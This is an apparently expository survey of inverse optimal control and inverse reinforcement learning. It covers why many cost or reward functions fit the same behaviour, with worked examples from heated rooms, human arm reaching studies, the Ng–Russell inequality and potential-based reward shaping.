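Three controllers that behaved identically with separate heaters behave differently with the shared heater, even in whether they turn the heat up or down. An observer who can install the shared heater can determine the weights from the new control law.

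Does genericity make this a rare problem? Jean and Maslovskaya argue that with noisy data one can always assume that the cost is unique. But a problem that is close to a product structure is almost as uninformative as one that has it. Suppose that a draught carries a little heat from the first room to the second, so that ẏ = εx + v. To first order in ε, the best law for the first heater becomes

u = −x − (ε/3)(β/α)y

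When the second room is too warm, the controller now cools the first room slightly to weaken the draught's effect, and the amount of cooling reveals the relative weights of the two rooms in the cost. For ε = 0.01, the coefficient of y is 0.0033 if the weights are equal and 0.0167 if the second room's weight is five times the first's. An observer who estimates this coefficient with an error of 0.02 cannot tell these cases apart, even though the cost is unique by the theorem.

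Jean and Maslovskaya tested their reconstruction method on a simulated system with three states and two controls. They used three optimal paths, sampled at 20 time steps, and repeated the reconstruction on 100 noisy copies at each noise level. At the highest level, the optimisation succeeded on 90 of the 100 copies. The relative errors in K and R never exceeded 0.4, and the reconstructed costs produced paths close to the true ones. They conclude that the method is stable. However, they averaged the estimates before calculating the errors, so the reported errors leave out much of the scatter that someone with a single noisy data set would face.

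### When two costs share a feedback law

Casti (1980) gave a more general result, which also covers nonlinear systems, in *On the general inverse problem of optimal control theory*. For fixed dynamics, he used dynamic programming to derive necessary and sufficient conditions for two costs to have the same optimal feedback law. Earlier results for quadratic costs follow as special cases.

The idea is to compare the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equations of the two costs. Let ẋ = f(x, u), let L₁ and L₂ be the costs per unit of time, and let V₁ and V₂ be the lowest total costs attainable from each state. For each cost, L + ∇V·f is zero at the optimal control and at least zero at any other. If both costs have the same optimal control, subtracting one equation from the other gives

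L₂ = L₁ − ∇W·f + D

where W = V₂ − V₁. The term ∇W·f is the total derivative of W along the path. The remainder D is zero at the optimal control and, if the control is free to vary in every direction, so is its derivative with respect to u.

These two terms correspond to the two freedoms in a one-coordinate Lagrangian. The total derivative has the same form in both settings. The remainder D changes how steeply the cost rises when the controller departs from its law, much as a multiplier changes a particle's inertia. For the two rooms, raising β by 1 adds y² + v², which equals (v + y)² minus the total derivative of y². Here D = (v + y)², which is zero while the second heater follows v = −y. When the rooms share a heater, v can no longer follow this law, so D affects the outcome.

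In nonlinear problems, this freedom makes it easy to find a cost under which every trajectory is optimal, which doesn't explain the observed ones. In *Linear Conic Optimization for Inverse Optimal Control*, Pauwels, Henrion and Lasserre (2014) use the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman conditions to certify optimality. Given a set of trajectories, a computer searches for a cost L and a function V such that L + ∇V·f is non-negative everywhere and zero on the observed trajectories. If it finds them, the trajectories are optimal for L. But L = 0 passes this test with V = 0, as does any L that is a total derivative, provided V meets the condition at the final state. As with Lagrangians, the search has to exclude such costs.

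Excluding L = 0 does not rule out every trivial solution. *On inverse optimal control via polynomial optimization* (2017) points out that if a function g(x, u) is zero along the observed trajectories, then L = g² is a valid cost with V = 0. The canonical cost (u + kx)² has this form. It is informative in Jean and Maslovskaya's theorem only because their observer also sees paths on which the cost cannot be zero.

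The 2017 paper also describes an infinite family of costs with the same control law, which is to move directly away from the origin at unit speed. Suppose that an agent with a maximum speed of 1 has to leave a disc, and that each moment inside has a positive cost that depends only on the distance from the centre. Moving straight outwards minimises the time spent at every distance, so the agent does this whether the cost is constant, rises towards the edge or falls. Its path therefore doesn't show how the cost varies with distance.

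Pauwels and colleagues criticise earlier methods for searching overly restrictive classes of costs. A wider class is less likely to exclude the true cost, but it also admits more costs that fit the same behaviour. Pauwels and colleagues do not address how to interpret the inferred cost or use it under new conditions, so their certificate establishes whether a suitable cost exists, but the user must choose among the candidates.

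### Controllers with a deadline

A fixed deadline can remove some of the ambiguity. For the first room, the costs 3x² + u² and (u + x)² differ only by the total derivative of x², and without a deadline both lead to u = −x. They lead to different control if the controller stops at a known time and the final temperature is free. With the cost (u + x)², the gain stays at 1 until the end. With the cost 3x² + u², the gain falls to 0.56 a quarter of a time unit before the deadline and to 0 at the deadline, because late effort has little time to affect the temperature. The total derivative matters here because the final temperature is free.

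*Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (Zhang, Umenberger and Hu, 2018) uses this effect. It assumes that A is invertible, that R is the identity matrix and that the final state has no extra cost. If the problem has n states and at least n + 2 time points, the feedback laws at successive steps then determine all of Q, including entries such as q₁₂ for the unit mass, which a law without a deadline does not determine.

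Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator*, treat the case where R is unknown. The controller minimises

x(T)ᵀFx(T) + ∫₀ᵀ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt

and the observer knows the gain K(t) at every moment up to the deadline T. If the observer already knows Q and F, R is unique if and only if the rows of K(t) are linearly independent over the whole period. If they are dependent, there is some combination of controls that the controller never uses, so its behaviour cannot reveal what that combination costs. Cao, Li and colleagues give a formula for all the remaining possibilities. They also show how to recover R from the gain at selected times, which can work even if the observer knows only F.

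For the two heated rooms, the rows of K(t) are independent, so R is unique by this theorem. This is consistent with the theorem on product structures, because an observer who knows Q already knows how much weight the cost gives each room. Setting R to the identity, as Zhang and colleagues do, also fixes the missing ratio between these weights.

A deadline can also make the dynamics identifiable. In a system with one state and ẋ = ax + bu, an observer who sees a constant gain k learns only the combined rate a − bk. If the gain changes as the deadline approaches, the observer sees this rate for several values of k and can solve for a and b. Yu, Ni and Jiang (2026), in *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics*, extend this to many states and controls, assuming that F is a known multiple of Q. They prove that A, B and the normalised cost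 are all identifiable if two indices are positive, one measuring how richly the gain varies over time and the other how strongly a change in Q and R would violate the optimality conditions.

The second index is zero for the two rooms, since raising one weight and lowering the other violates no condition. It would be positive but small for rooms with a weak draught. Yu and colleagues show that their error bounds grow rapidly as an index approaches zero, so an engineer can use the indices to check whether the data can determine a formally unique cost.

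Even when observed behaviour doesn't determine a unique cost, it can determine the actions in new states. Jin and colleagues study a controller that plans a fixed number of steps ahead, takes the first action and then plans again. They prove that if the dynamics and planning horizon stay the same, all costs that reproduce the observed actions also give the same actions throughout the affine hull of the observed states, which is the smallest point, line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space that contains them. With one state variable and one control variable, two different observed states are enough to predict the action everywhere, even if the cost has three unknown parameters. For two heated rooms, the result would cover unrecorded temperatures in the affine hull, but not a breakdown that leaves both rooms sharing one heater, because that changes the dynamics.

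## Human arm movements

Since the 1980s, neuroscientists have used recordings of people reaching for targets to try to infer what objective human arm movements minimise. A hand can travel between two points along infinitely many paths and at infinitely many speeds, yet most people move in much the same way. *Formation and control of optimal trajectory in human multijoint arm movement* (Uno, Kawato and Suzuki, 1989) describes Morasso's 1981 recordings, in which the hand usually followed a roughly straight path and its speed rose to a single peak and fell again in a bell-shaped curve. The shoulder and elbow angles, however, changed differently in different parts of the workspace.

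### Three costs for the same movement

In 1985 Flash and Hogan proposed that people minimise jerk, the rate of change of acceleration. For a hand at (x, y) that moves for a time T, the cost is

½ ∫₀ᵀ (x⃛² + y⃛²) dt

The Euler–Lagrange equation for this cost sets the sixth derivative of each coordinate to zero, so x is a fifth-degree polynomial in time. If the hand starts at x₀ and ends at x₁, with zero velocity and acceleration at both ends, these six conditions determine the polynomial. With s = t/T,

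x = x₀ + (x₁ − x₀)(10s³ − 15s⁴ + 6s⁵)

The formula for y is the same, so the path is a straight line. The speed is proportional to s²(1 − s)², a symmetrical bell-shaped curve whose peak is 1.875 times the mean speed. A hand that travels 30 cm in 0.7 seconds would reach 0.8 metres per second halfway.

Uno and colleagues found it "very strange" that the best movement should not depend on the length of the arm, the load or any outside force. They proposed that people minimise changes in the torques τᵢ at the joints:

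½ ∫₀ᵀ Σ (dτᵢ/dt)² dt

In an arm with two joints, each segment's motion exerts forces on the other, so this objective has no simple solution and they computed the best movements by repeated approximation. For reaches in front of the body, these movements agreed fairly well with the minimum-jerk movements.

Harris and Wolpert suggested in 1998 that smoothness is a by-product of accuracy. The signals that drive the muscles are noisy, and the noise grows with the strength of the signal, so a violent movement is likely to miss. In a linear model of the arm, the variance of the final position is

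V = k ∫₀ᵀ h(T − t)² u(t)² dt

where u is the command to the muscles, k sets the noise level and h(T − t) is the effect of a brief command at time t on the final position. The movement that minimises V is again smooth. But V is also a penalty on effort whose weight varies over time. Someone who sees only the average movement cannot tell whether the person is avoiding error or avoiding effort weighted in this way.

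In *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning*, Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues (2011) list all three models among those that acceptably predict ordinary reaches in a horizontal plane.

### Exact ties and near-ties

If a forearm with inertia I turns only at the elbow, in a horizontal plane and without friction, the torque is Iθ̈, where θ is the elbow angle. The torque-change cost is then I² times the cost of jerk in the elbow angle. The same movements minimise both costs, so no recording of this forearm's movements could distinguish between them.

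Muscles also resist motion. Nakano, Imamizu and colleagues (1999), in *Quantitative Examinations of Internal Representations for Arm Trajectory Planning*, therefore proposed a cost on changes in the "commanded" torque, which includes the torque needed to overcome the muscles' viscosity b. For the forearm this torque is Iθ̈ + bθ̇, and the square of its rate of change is

(Iθ⃛ + bθ̈)² = I²θ⃛² + b²θ̈² + d(Ibθ̈²)/dt

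The last term is a total derivative, so it contributes nothing here because the acceleration is zero at both ends. The remaining terms are a mixture of jerk and acceleration, and the movement that minimizes this mixture differs slightly from the one that minimizes jerk alone.

The table compares this cost with others in the family that *Interpreting the kinematic theory of rapid human movement* describes, each of which penalises the square of one derivative of position. It assumes that the fingertip travels 30 cm. For the commanded torque, it uses a duration of 0.55 seconds and the inertia and viscosity that Nakano and colleagues give for one participant's forearm (0.043 kg m² and 0.81 kg m²/s).

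| Quantity penalised | Peak speed ÷ mean speed | Largest distance from the minimum-jerk position |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 1.50 | 1.6 cm |
| Change in commanded torque | 1.74 | 0.5 cm |
| Jerk | 1.875 | 0 |
| Rate of change of jerk | 2.19 | 1.1 cm |

In the two-joint movements that Berret and colleagues recorded, the speed ratio ranged from 1.8 to 2.1. This counts against the acceleration cost, but a gap of half a centimetre is easy to miss because movements vary from one reach to the next.

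More data can distinguish two objectives that predict slightly different arm movements, but not two that predict identical ones. If the fingertip's position at a given moment varies across reaches with a standard deviation of 2 cm, the average of 100 reaches has a standard error of 2 mm, which is small enough to detect a 5 mm difference between the predictions.

Averaging does not correct a wrong model of the arm, however. Uno and colleagues assumed a viscosity of 0.08, about a tenth of later estimates, and a forearm inertia of 0.1, more than twice later estimates. Nakano and colleagues, including Kawato from the original team, report that the 1989 predictions resembled real movements only because of this combination of errors. Correcting either value alone gives paths quite unlike the real ones. The evidence for a cost therefore depends on the accuracy of the arm model used with it.

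### Movements that separate the costs

Uno and colleagues looked for reaches on which minimum jerk and minimum torque change make different predictions. One such reach began with the arm stretched out to the side and ended in front of the body. Minimum jerk always predicts a straight path, while minimum torque change predicts a gentle outward curve for this reach. Almost all the paths of the 16 participants curved gently outwards, and none curved inwards.

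In another test, the hand had to pass through one of two intermediate points on its way to the target, placed as mirror images on either side of the straight line. Minimum jerk predicts mirror-image movements with identical speeds. The hand's speed instead peaked once when the point lay further from the body and twice when it lay nearer, as minimum torque change predicts. A spring attached to the hand also bent the path, even after practice.

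Nakano and colleagues were concerned that a few selected movements could determine which cost function appeared to fit best, so they recorded 400 reaches from each of three people, half in a horizontal plane and half in a vertical one. They compared four cost functions: jerk of the hand, jerk of the joint angles, change in actual torque and change in commanded torque. Minimising the change in commanded torque came closest to reproducing the recorded curvature, position, velocity, acceleration and torque. It also predicts that slower reaches curve more, which a further experiment confirmed.

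Researchers still disagreed about whether the cost was on motion or on forces. Nakano and colleagues cite four studies in which people adapted to altered forces as a cost on motion alone would predict, and five sets of results that favour a cost involving forces. They suggest that the results depend on how thoroughly participants had learned the new forces and on whether those forces were strong enough to change the best path.

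### Reaching to a bar

Berret and colleagues instead let people choose where on the target to reach. Twenty right-handed adults sat in front of a vertical bar 2.5 metres high, at 85% of an arm's length from the shoulder. They looked at the bar, closed their eyes and touched it at any height they liked in a single quick movement. Each person made 20 reaches from each of five starting postures, for a total of 2,000.

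A simplified arm shows why the free endpoint helps. Suppose the cost gives weight a to jerk at the shoulder and weight b to jerk at the elbow. If the experimenter fixes the final posture, each joint follows the minimum-jerk polynomial whatever the weights are. This is the same product structure as in the example of the two heated rooms, so the observed movement doesn't determine the ratio of a to b.

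Now suppose that any pair of rotations adding up to 60° reaches the bar. The cost of turning a joint through an angle Δ in a fixed time is proportional to Δ², so the person minimises aΔ₁² + bΔ₂², where a and b are the weights on shoulder and elbow jerk. The solution satisfies aΔ₁ = bΔ₂. With equal weights, both joints turn 30°. If shoulder jerk has twice the weight of elbow jerk, the shoulder turns 20° and the elbow 40°. Turning one joint less now means turning the other more, so the ratio of the weights can be inferred from where the hand lands.

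The landing place is a noisy guide to a person's weights, though, because the cost changes little near its minimum. With equal weights, turning the shoulder 20° and the elbow 40° would give a cost only 11% above the minimum. Berret and colleagues found similar flat regions on the real bar, where the choice of height changed the cost by less than 10%.

### Fitting a mixture of costs

Berret and colleagues took eight costs from earlier research:

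- jerk of the hand
- jerk of the joint angles
- acceleration of the joint angles
- torque
- change in torque
- mechanical energy, measured as the absolute work done by the torques
- neural effort, the size of the motor command
- the length of the path, in a geometry based on kinetic energy

They allowed any weighted sum with non-negative weights. Since only the ratios matter, seven numbers were free.

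The fitting method has two levels. For a given set of weights, the inner level computes the best movement from each starting posture. The outer level compares these movements with the participant's average movements and adjusts the weights to reduce the differences in position and curvature. Fitting all 20 participants required solving the inner problem about 10,000 times.

The remaining error ranged from 1.7 to 6.5 cm per person, with a mean of 3.6 cm. On average, energy made up about 40% of the fitted cost and joint smoothness (the acceleration and jerk of the joint angles) about 35%. Fifteen of the 20 people clearly fitted this pattern. Two others reached to points scattered across the bar, and their fitted costs contained no energy term.

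For a stricter comparison, Berret and colleagues gave everyone the same mixture, with weights of 10 for energy and 1 for joint acceleration, and tested it against each cost alone. The mixture gave the smallest area between predicted and recorded paths, but it did not win on every measure:

| Cost | Average error in landing height | Path from the two postures that best separated the costs |
|---|---|---|
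| Joint smoothness | about 5 cm | Bends down, unlike the recorded paths |
| Energy | about 11 cm | Bends up too far |
| Mixture | about 8 cm | Close to the recorded paths |

Neural effort was the worst predictor of landing height, with an error of 23 cm. No cost function fully accounted for the timing. People spent only 42% of the movement speeding up, and the mixture predicted a shorter slowing-down phase than they showed.

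Berret and colleagues conclude that the brain combines energy and smoothness. The curvature results are the best evidence for this, because the two costs produce opposite errors. The overall fit is weaker evidence, because a mixture with adjustable weights includes each cost alone as a special case, so with the best weights it fits at least as well as either one. Using the same weights for everyone reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it, since the 10:1 ratio came from the same people's movements. Berret and colleagues also acknowledge that a theory in which the brain may combine any costs to suit the task could be unfalsifiable.

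*Adaptive use of interaction torque during arm reaching movement* compared a composite cost with three simple ones, based on motion, torque and energy. The composite cost predicted hand positions with an average error of 5.5 cm, against 6.2 cm for the motion cost, but the standard deviations exceeded 3 cm and the difference was not significant. The torque and energy costs did much worse, with errors of 11.4 and 15.5 cm. The data therefore ruled out torque alone and energy alone as explanations, but gave no reason to prefer the composite cost to motion alone.

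### Noise in the recordings

Berret and colleagues compared positions because each differentiation amplifies measurement error. A 1 mm error that oscillates ten times a second can add as much as 248 m/s³ of jerk, while the jerk of a smooth 30 cm reach lasting 0.7 seconds never exceeds about 52 m/s³. Squaring the jerk makes this worse, because positive and negative errors no longer cancel in the average. *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems* (2026) points out more generally that observation noise changes the statistical distribution of the recorded states and actions, so the method has to account for it.

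Two-level methods are slow because they solve a control problem for every set of weights they try. A faster approach finds the weights for which the recorded movement comes closest to satisfying the optimality conditions, but it is sensitive to noise. *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control* (Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet, 2025) rewrites the two-level problem as a single-level one. On a simulated planar reach, this version gave equivalent results 15 times faster and tolerated very large noise.

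Such a simulation tests whether a method can recover weights that exist. With real people, the assumed costs or the model of the arm may be wrong, and robustness to noise does not correct those errors. *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes inverse optimal control as highly sensitive to measurement noise and modelling errors, and casts doubt on the existence of a single universal cost.

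### The list of candidate costs

Inverse optimal control of this kind can only rank the costs on the researcher's list and their combinations. Berret and colleagues left out models that involve randomness because these did not fit their mathematical framework, so their experiment did not test minimum variance, one of the main rivals. They also left out abstract costs such as polynomials, which might have fitted the data but had no physiological meaning. They ran the search from several starting points to guard against a poor choice of weights, but this does not help if the right cost is missing from the list.

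Researchers continue to propose new candidate costs. Kawato, Suzuki and Uno (1989) proposed a cost on changes in muscle tension in *Minimum muscle-tension-change model which reproduces human arm movement*, and Katayama (2025) proposed one on changes in muscle stress in *Computational model to reproduce fingertip trajectories and arm postures*. *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions* (2025) offers a way to judge whether a set of candidate costs is good enough.

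A single objective can also look like a mixture when the true cost is missing from the researcher's list. Suppose that a person minimises changes in commanded torque at the elbow, but the list contains only jerk and acceleration of the elbow angle. By the identity for the forearm, a mixture with weights I² and b² fits all of this person's reaches perfectly, so the researcher would wrongly conclude that the brain combines two costs. If the person then picked up a heavy object, the moment of inertia I would increase and the inferred weights would no longer be right.

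## An agent that always acts optimally in one known environment

Noisy recordings and inaccurate models of the arm caused much of the difficulty with human reaching. Suppose instead that the observer knows the probability of every outcome of every action and what the agent does in every state, and that the agent never makes a mistake. Many reward functions still fit the agent's behaviour, but a short formula describes all of them.

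### The Ng–Russell inequality

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell started with rewards that depend only on the current state. List these rewards in a column R. For each action a, let P_a be the matrix whose rows give the probabilities of the next state after a, and let P_π be the corresponding matrix for the observed policy π. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

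(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here I is the identity matrix, and the inequality has to hold in every state.

The inverse matrix equals I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …, so multiplying it by R adds up the reward now, the discounted expected reward one step later, and so on. The result is the column V of state values under the observed policy. Multiplying V by P_a gives the expected value of the next state after action a. The inequality therefore means that the agent could not get a higher expected next-state value in any state by choosing a different action. The current state's reward doesn't affect the comparison because the agent receives it whatever it does.

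The agent in the two-state example switches in A and stays in B, with γ = 0.9. Its values are V(B) = 10R_B and V(A) = R_A + 9R_B. In both states the observed action leads to B and the other action leads to A, so the inequality is V(B) ≥ V(A), which simplifies to

R_B ≥ R_A

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treats two state rewards as equivalent if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, because such rewards lead to the same optimal policies in every environment. Every non-constant reward with R_B ≥ R_A is equivalent to a reward of 0 in A and 1 in B. So in this small example, behaviour determines a non-constant state reward up to equivalence, which is the most that any behaviour could determine.

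With a third state, the agent's behaviour no longer determines its rewards up to a change of units and an added constant. Suppose the agent can move from any of A, B and C to any other or stay where it is, and it always goes to C and stays there. The inequality now requires only that R_C is at least as large as R_A and R_B. The rewards 0, 0.9 and 1 for A, B and C fit, and so do 0.9, 0 and 1. If someone closes off C, an agent with the first set of rewards goes to B and an agent with the second goes to A. The same paper calls this ambiguity experimental unidentifiability, because further experiments can remove it. It calls the freedom to change the units or add a constant representational, because no experiment can remove that.

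A constant reward makes the left side of the inequality zero for every policy, so at least one reward always fits, whereas some laws of motion have no Lagrangian. But a constant reward is as uninformative as the Lagrangian L = 0, and it is the only state reward that fits an agent that always switches between A and B.

Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, give the version for rewards that also depend on the action. It adds the difference in immediate reward:

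R_π − R_a + γ(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R_π ≥ 0

where R_π lists the rewards for the observed actions and R_a those for action a. Rewards of this kind can also make always switching strictly best.

### Choosing one reward

Any positive multiple of a fitting reward also fits, and so does the sum of two fitting rewards, so the fitting rewards form a cone. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) fixes the scale by considering only rewards whose values are non-negative and add up to 1. The remaining set is smaller but usually still infinite.

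To pick a single reward function, Ng and Russell limited the size of each reward and maximised a total over all states. For each state, they took the gap between the value of the observed action and the value of the next best one. They added up these gaps and subtracted a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute rewards. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, the penalty encourages simple reward functions that are non-zero in only a few states.

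The three-state agent shows how much depends on λ, which the analyst chooses. If each reward must lie between −1 and 1, the rule gives:

| Penalty λ | Reward in A | Reward in B | Reward in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.35 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Between 1.35 and 2.7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Above 2.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A and B receive the same reward in every row, although the agent may strongly prefer one to the other. An observer who used this result to predict the agent's behaviour when C closes would expect it to be indifferent between A and B. But if the true rewards for A, B and C are 0, 0.9 and 1, the agent will always go to B.

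Other researchers have changed the rule. Choi and Kim add up the gaps to all the alternative actions instead of only the nearest, because they found that the original rule can fail when several policies are optimal. Ng and Russell's method for observed trajectories compares the observed policy with a list of other policies, and counts the shortfall double if the observed policy does worse than one of them. Choi and Kim point out that this factor of two was a heuristic choice. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*, propose a criterion based on an average, because the fitting rewards may lead to different policies in a new setting.

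All the fitting rewards explain the behaviour equally well, so each of these rules for choosing one is a convention, like measuring height from sea level. A prediction for another environment may depend on which rule is used.

### Potential shaping

Some changes to a reward function leave optimal behaviour unchanged in every environment. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified them in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* while studying the extra rewards that designers often add to guide a slow learner, which can have unwanted effects. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts how Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

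Klassen illustrates the problem with a simple path on which each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. If every step forward also earns a bonus of 3, a step forward followed by a step back gives a total of 2 − 1 = 1. Without discounting, an agent can earn more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. Subtracting the bonus whenever the agent moves back fixes this.

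In general, the designer chooses a number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. This is potential shaping. Over a trajectory of T steps, the additional rewards sum to

Σ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

where t runs from 0 to T − 1. Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain. If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the last term vanishes as T grows. The total discounted reward of every infinite trajectory therefore changes by −Φ(s₀), an amount that depends only on the starting state. The agent's choices and the outcomes of random events make no difference to it, so the optimal policies stay the same. Klassen adds that shaping also preserves near-optimal policies, because every policy's value changes by the same amount.

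Adding a constant k to every reward is the special case where every state has potential −k/(1 − γ). Setting each state's potential equal to its value is more revealing. In the two-state example with reward 0 in A and 1 in B, the values are 9 and 10. Staying in A then earns 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9, and switching from B to A earns 1 + 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −0.9. The two optimal actions earn 0. Every state now has a value of zero, and the reward for each action is its advantage, which is its value minus the value of the best action in that state. Someone who looked only at these rewards might conclude that the agent dislikes two moves and has no interest in being in B.

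The shaped reward must depend on the move from s to s′ rather than on the action. If both actions in B now lead to A, each earns −0.9 and the agent is indifferent between them, as it was before shaping. An observer who recorded the rewards in B as 0 for "stay" and −0.9 for "switch" would wrongly predict a preference between two actions with the same result.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that potential shaping is the only way to add a term to the reward and leave the optimal policies unchanged whatever the transition probabilities and original reward are. Any other term leads to a suboptimal policy for some combination of the two.

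The requirement is much weaker for an observer of one agent in one environment, since the change only has to preserve the policy they saw. For example, the earlier penalty of 5 for switching out of A meets this requirement but changes the policy in another environment.

### Shaping as a gradient

*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) shows that the converse doesn't require every conceivable environment and holds under a much weaker condition. The paper uses a graph whose points are states and whose arrows are transitions that might be possible. The graph represents partial knowledge, so a missing arrow means that a transition certainly cannot happen, while an arrow that is present allows any probability, including zero.

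On this graph, Jenner and colleagues define the discounted gradient of a potential Φ as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is the shaping term. The discounted total reward along a trajectory is the counterpart of a line integral. In physics, a force field is conservative if the work it does on a moving object depends only on where the object starts and ends. Jenner and colleagues call a reward function conservative if all infinite trajectories from the same state have the same discounted total reward.

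The calculation for potential shaping shows that the gradient of a bounded potential is conservative. The converse also holds. If F is a conservative reward, let G(s) be the total discounted reward from state s. Then G(s) = F(s, a, s′) + γG(s′) for every transition, so F is the shaping term with Φ = −G.

A local test, similar to the curl of a vector field, compares the discounted totals of two-step routes between the same pair of states. For the penalty of 5, waiting in A and then switching gives 0 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4.5, while switching and then staying in B gives −5. Since the totals differ, this penalty is not a shaping term.

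The converse by Ng and colleagues assumes that any action might lead from any state to any other. Jenner and colleagues show that potential shaping is still the only safe addition under the weaker assumption of "distinguishing actions". That is, if a state has arrows to two different states, there must be two different actions that could produce those transitions. For instance, a designer may know that a robot on a grid moves only to neighbouring squares, without knowing where the walls are or how reliable its motors are.

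The role of this condition is clearest when the original reward is zero everywhere. Every policy is then optimal, so a safe addition F must keep them all optimal. If F gives more reward along one trajectory than along another from the same state, and the agent can choose between them, some policies are no longer optimal. If the agent has no such choice, F may leave every policy optimal. For example, if a coin toss takes place before the agent's first decision, a reward of 5 for heads is not conservative, but it does not change any optimal policy.

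The theorem by Jenner and colleagues covers every original reward, so knowing the environment does not by itself make the penalty of 5 safe. In the two-state example, each action has one certain destination and the graph allows only one environment. The penalty does not change the policy if the reward in B is 1, but if the reward is 0.1, remaining in B is worth only 1 and the agent will no longer accept a penalty of 5 to get there. The observer's extra freedom therefore comes from having to preserve only one policy.

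Jenner and colleagues compare shaping with the total-derivative terms of mechanics. The reward function corresponds to the Lagrangian and the discounted total reward to the action, while the shaping term γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ) is a discounted form of dΦ/dt. Reward potentials can depend explicitly on time, as total-derivative terms can. They acknowledge that the comparison has limits, because agents usually act in discrete steps and face random outcomes, which makes the Euler–Lagrange equation harder to apply.

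Another difference is that a mechanical path has two fixed endpoints, whereas an agent's trajectory has only a fixed start, so the potential has to be bounded. Suppose an agent at 0 on a number line chooses left or right and must then keep going. Moving right earns 1 per step and moving left earns nothing, so with γ = 0.9 the totals are 10 and 0. This reward is a gradient, and its potential is zero on the left and 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γⁿ at the point n on the right. The potential grows so fast that γⁿΦ(n) approaches 10 instead of 0, so shaping with it makes an otherwise indifferent agent prefer going right. The runaway paths in Moreno-Bote's problem were possible for the same reason.

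Jenner and colleagues also provide a convention for choosing among rewards related by shaping, which is to take the one with the smallest sum of squares. For the two-state example this gives about −0.47 for staying in A, 0.47 for staying in B, 0.02 for switching out of A and −0.02 for switching out of B. The result depends on how the sum weights each transition. Unlike the choice between A and B in the three-state example, this convention cannot affect predictions of optimal behaviour, because shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment.

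### Rescaling the advantages

The multiplier of a law of motion also has a counterpart for rewards, and deriving it takes only a few steps.

Write V(s) for the value of a state under optimal behaviour and A(s, a) for the advantage of action a in state s. (The advantage always has two arguments, which distinguishes it from the state A.) The value of an action is R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)], where E denotes the average over possible next states. Subtracting V(s) gives the advantage, so

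R(s, a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] + A(s, a)

The first two terms are potential shaping with Φ = −V, averaged over the next state. The advantage is zero for optimal actions and negative for all others. Now multiply it by any positive function c(s):

R_c(s, a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] + c(s)A(s, a)

If the state values under this new reward are still V, then taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards is worth V(s) + c(s)A(s, a). The largest of these values in each state is V(s), because the best action has an advantage of zero. V therefore satisfies the Bellman equation for the new reward, which requires each state's value to equal the value of its best action. With γ below 1, the equation has only one bounded solution, so V is the value function and the optimal actions are unchanged.

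In the two-state example the values are 9 and 10, and each wrong action has an advantage of −0.9. Multiplying the advantage by ten in A changes the reward for staying there from 0 to

9 − 0.9 × 9 + 10 × (−0.9) = −8.1

and leaves the other three rewards alone. The agent still switches in A and stays in B. The next table compares this reward with the others that fit the same policy. Its last column shows how large a bonus someone would have to offer for each step spent staying in A before the agent stopped leaving.

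| Reward function | Stay in A | Switch in A | Stay in B | Switch in B | Bonus needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Shaped with Φ = V | −0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.9 | 0.9 |
| Advantage in A multiplied by 10 | −8.1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Penalty of 5 for leaving A | 0 | −5 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |

Shaping changes three of the four rewards but not the agent's response to the bonus. Multiplying the advantage changes only one reward, but a bonus must then be ten times as large to change the agent's behaviour. The function c(s) is thus like the multiplier g in mechanics, which acts as a particle's inertia. Neither affects the system's usual behaviour, but both determine how strongly it resists an outside influence. An experimenter could measure c(s) by applying a bonus of known size, just as they could measure g by applying a known push.

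The penalty of 5 makes both kinds of change. It lowers the value of A from 9 to 4, which is a change of potential. It also multiplies the advantage of the wrong action by 4/9 in A and by 6 in B.

The observer can choose the agent's multiplier c(s) independently in each state, whereas for a mechanical system with one coordinate, choosing the multiplier g at a single moment fixes it along the whole trajectory. But c must be positive, while g only has to be non-zero, because an agent maximises its reward and a mechanical system only makes its action stationary.

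### All the changes that keep a policy optimal

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe every reward change that preserves the optimal actions in a known environment. A new reward R₂ has the same optimal actions as the old one if and only if some function Ψ of the state satisfies

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

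for every state and action, with equality exactly when a was optimal under the old reward. Ψ is the value function of the new reward, and the difference between the two sides is the size of the new advantage. The rescaled reward R_c meets this condition with Ψ = V.

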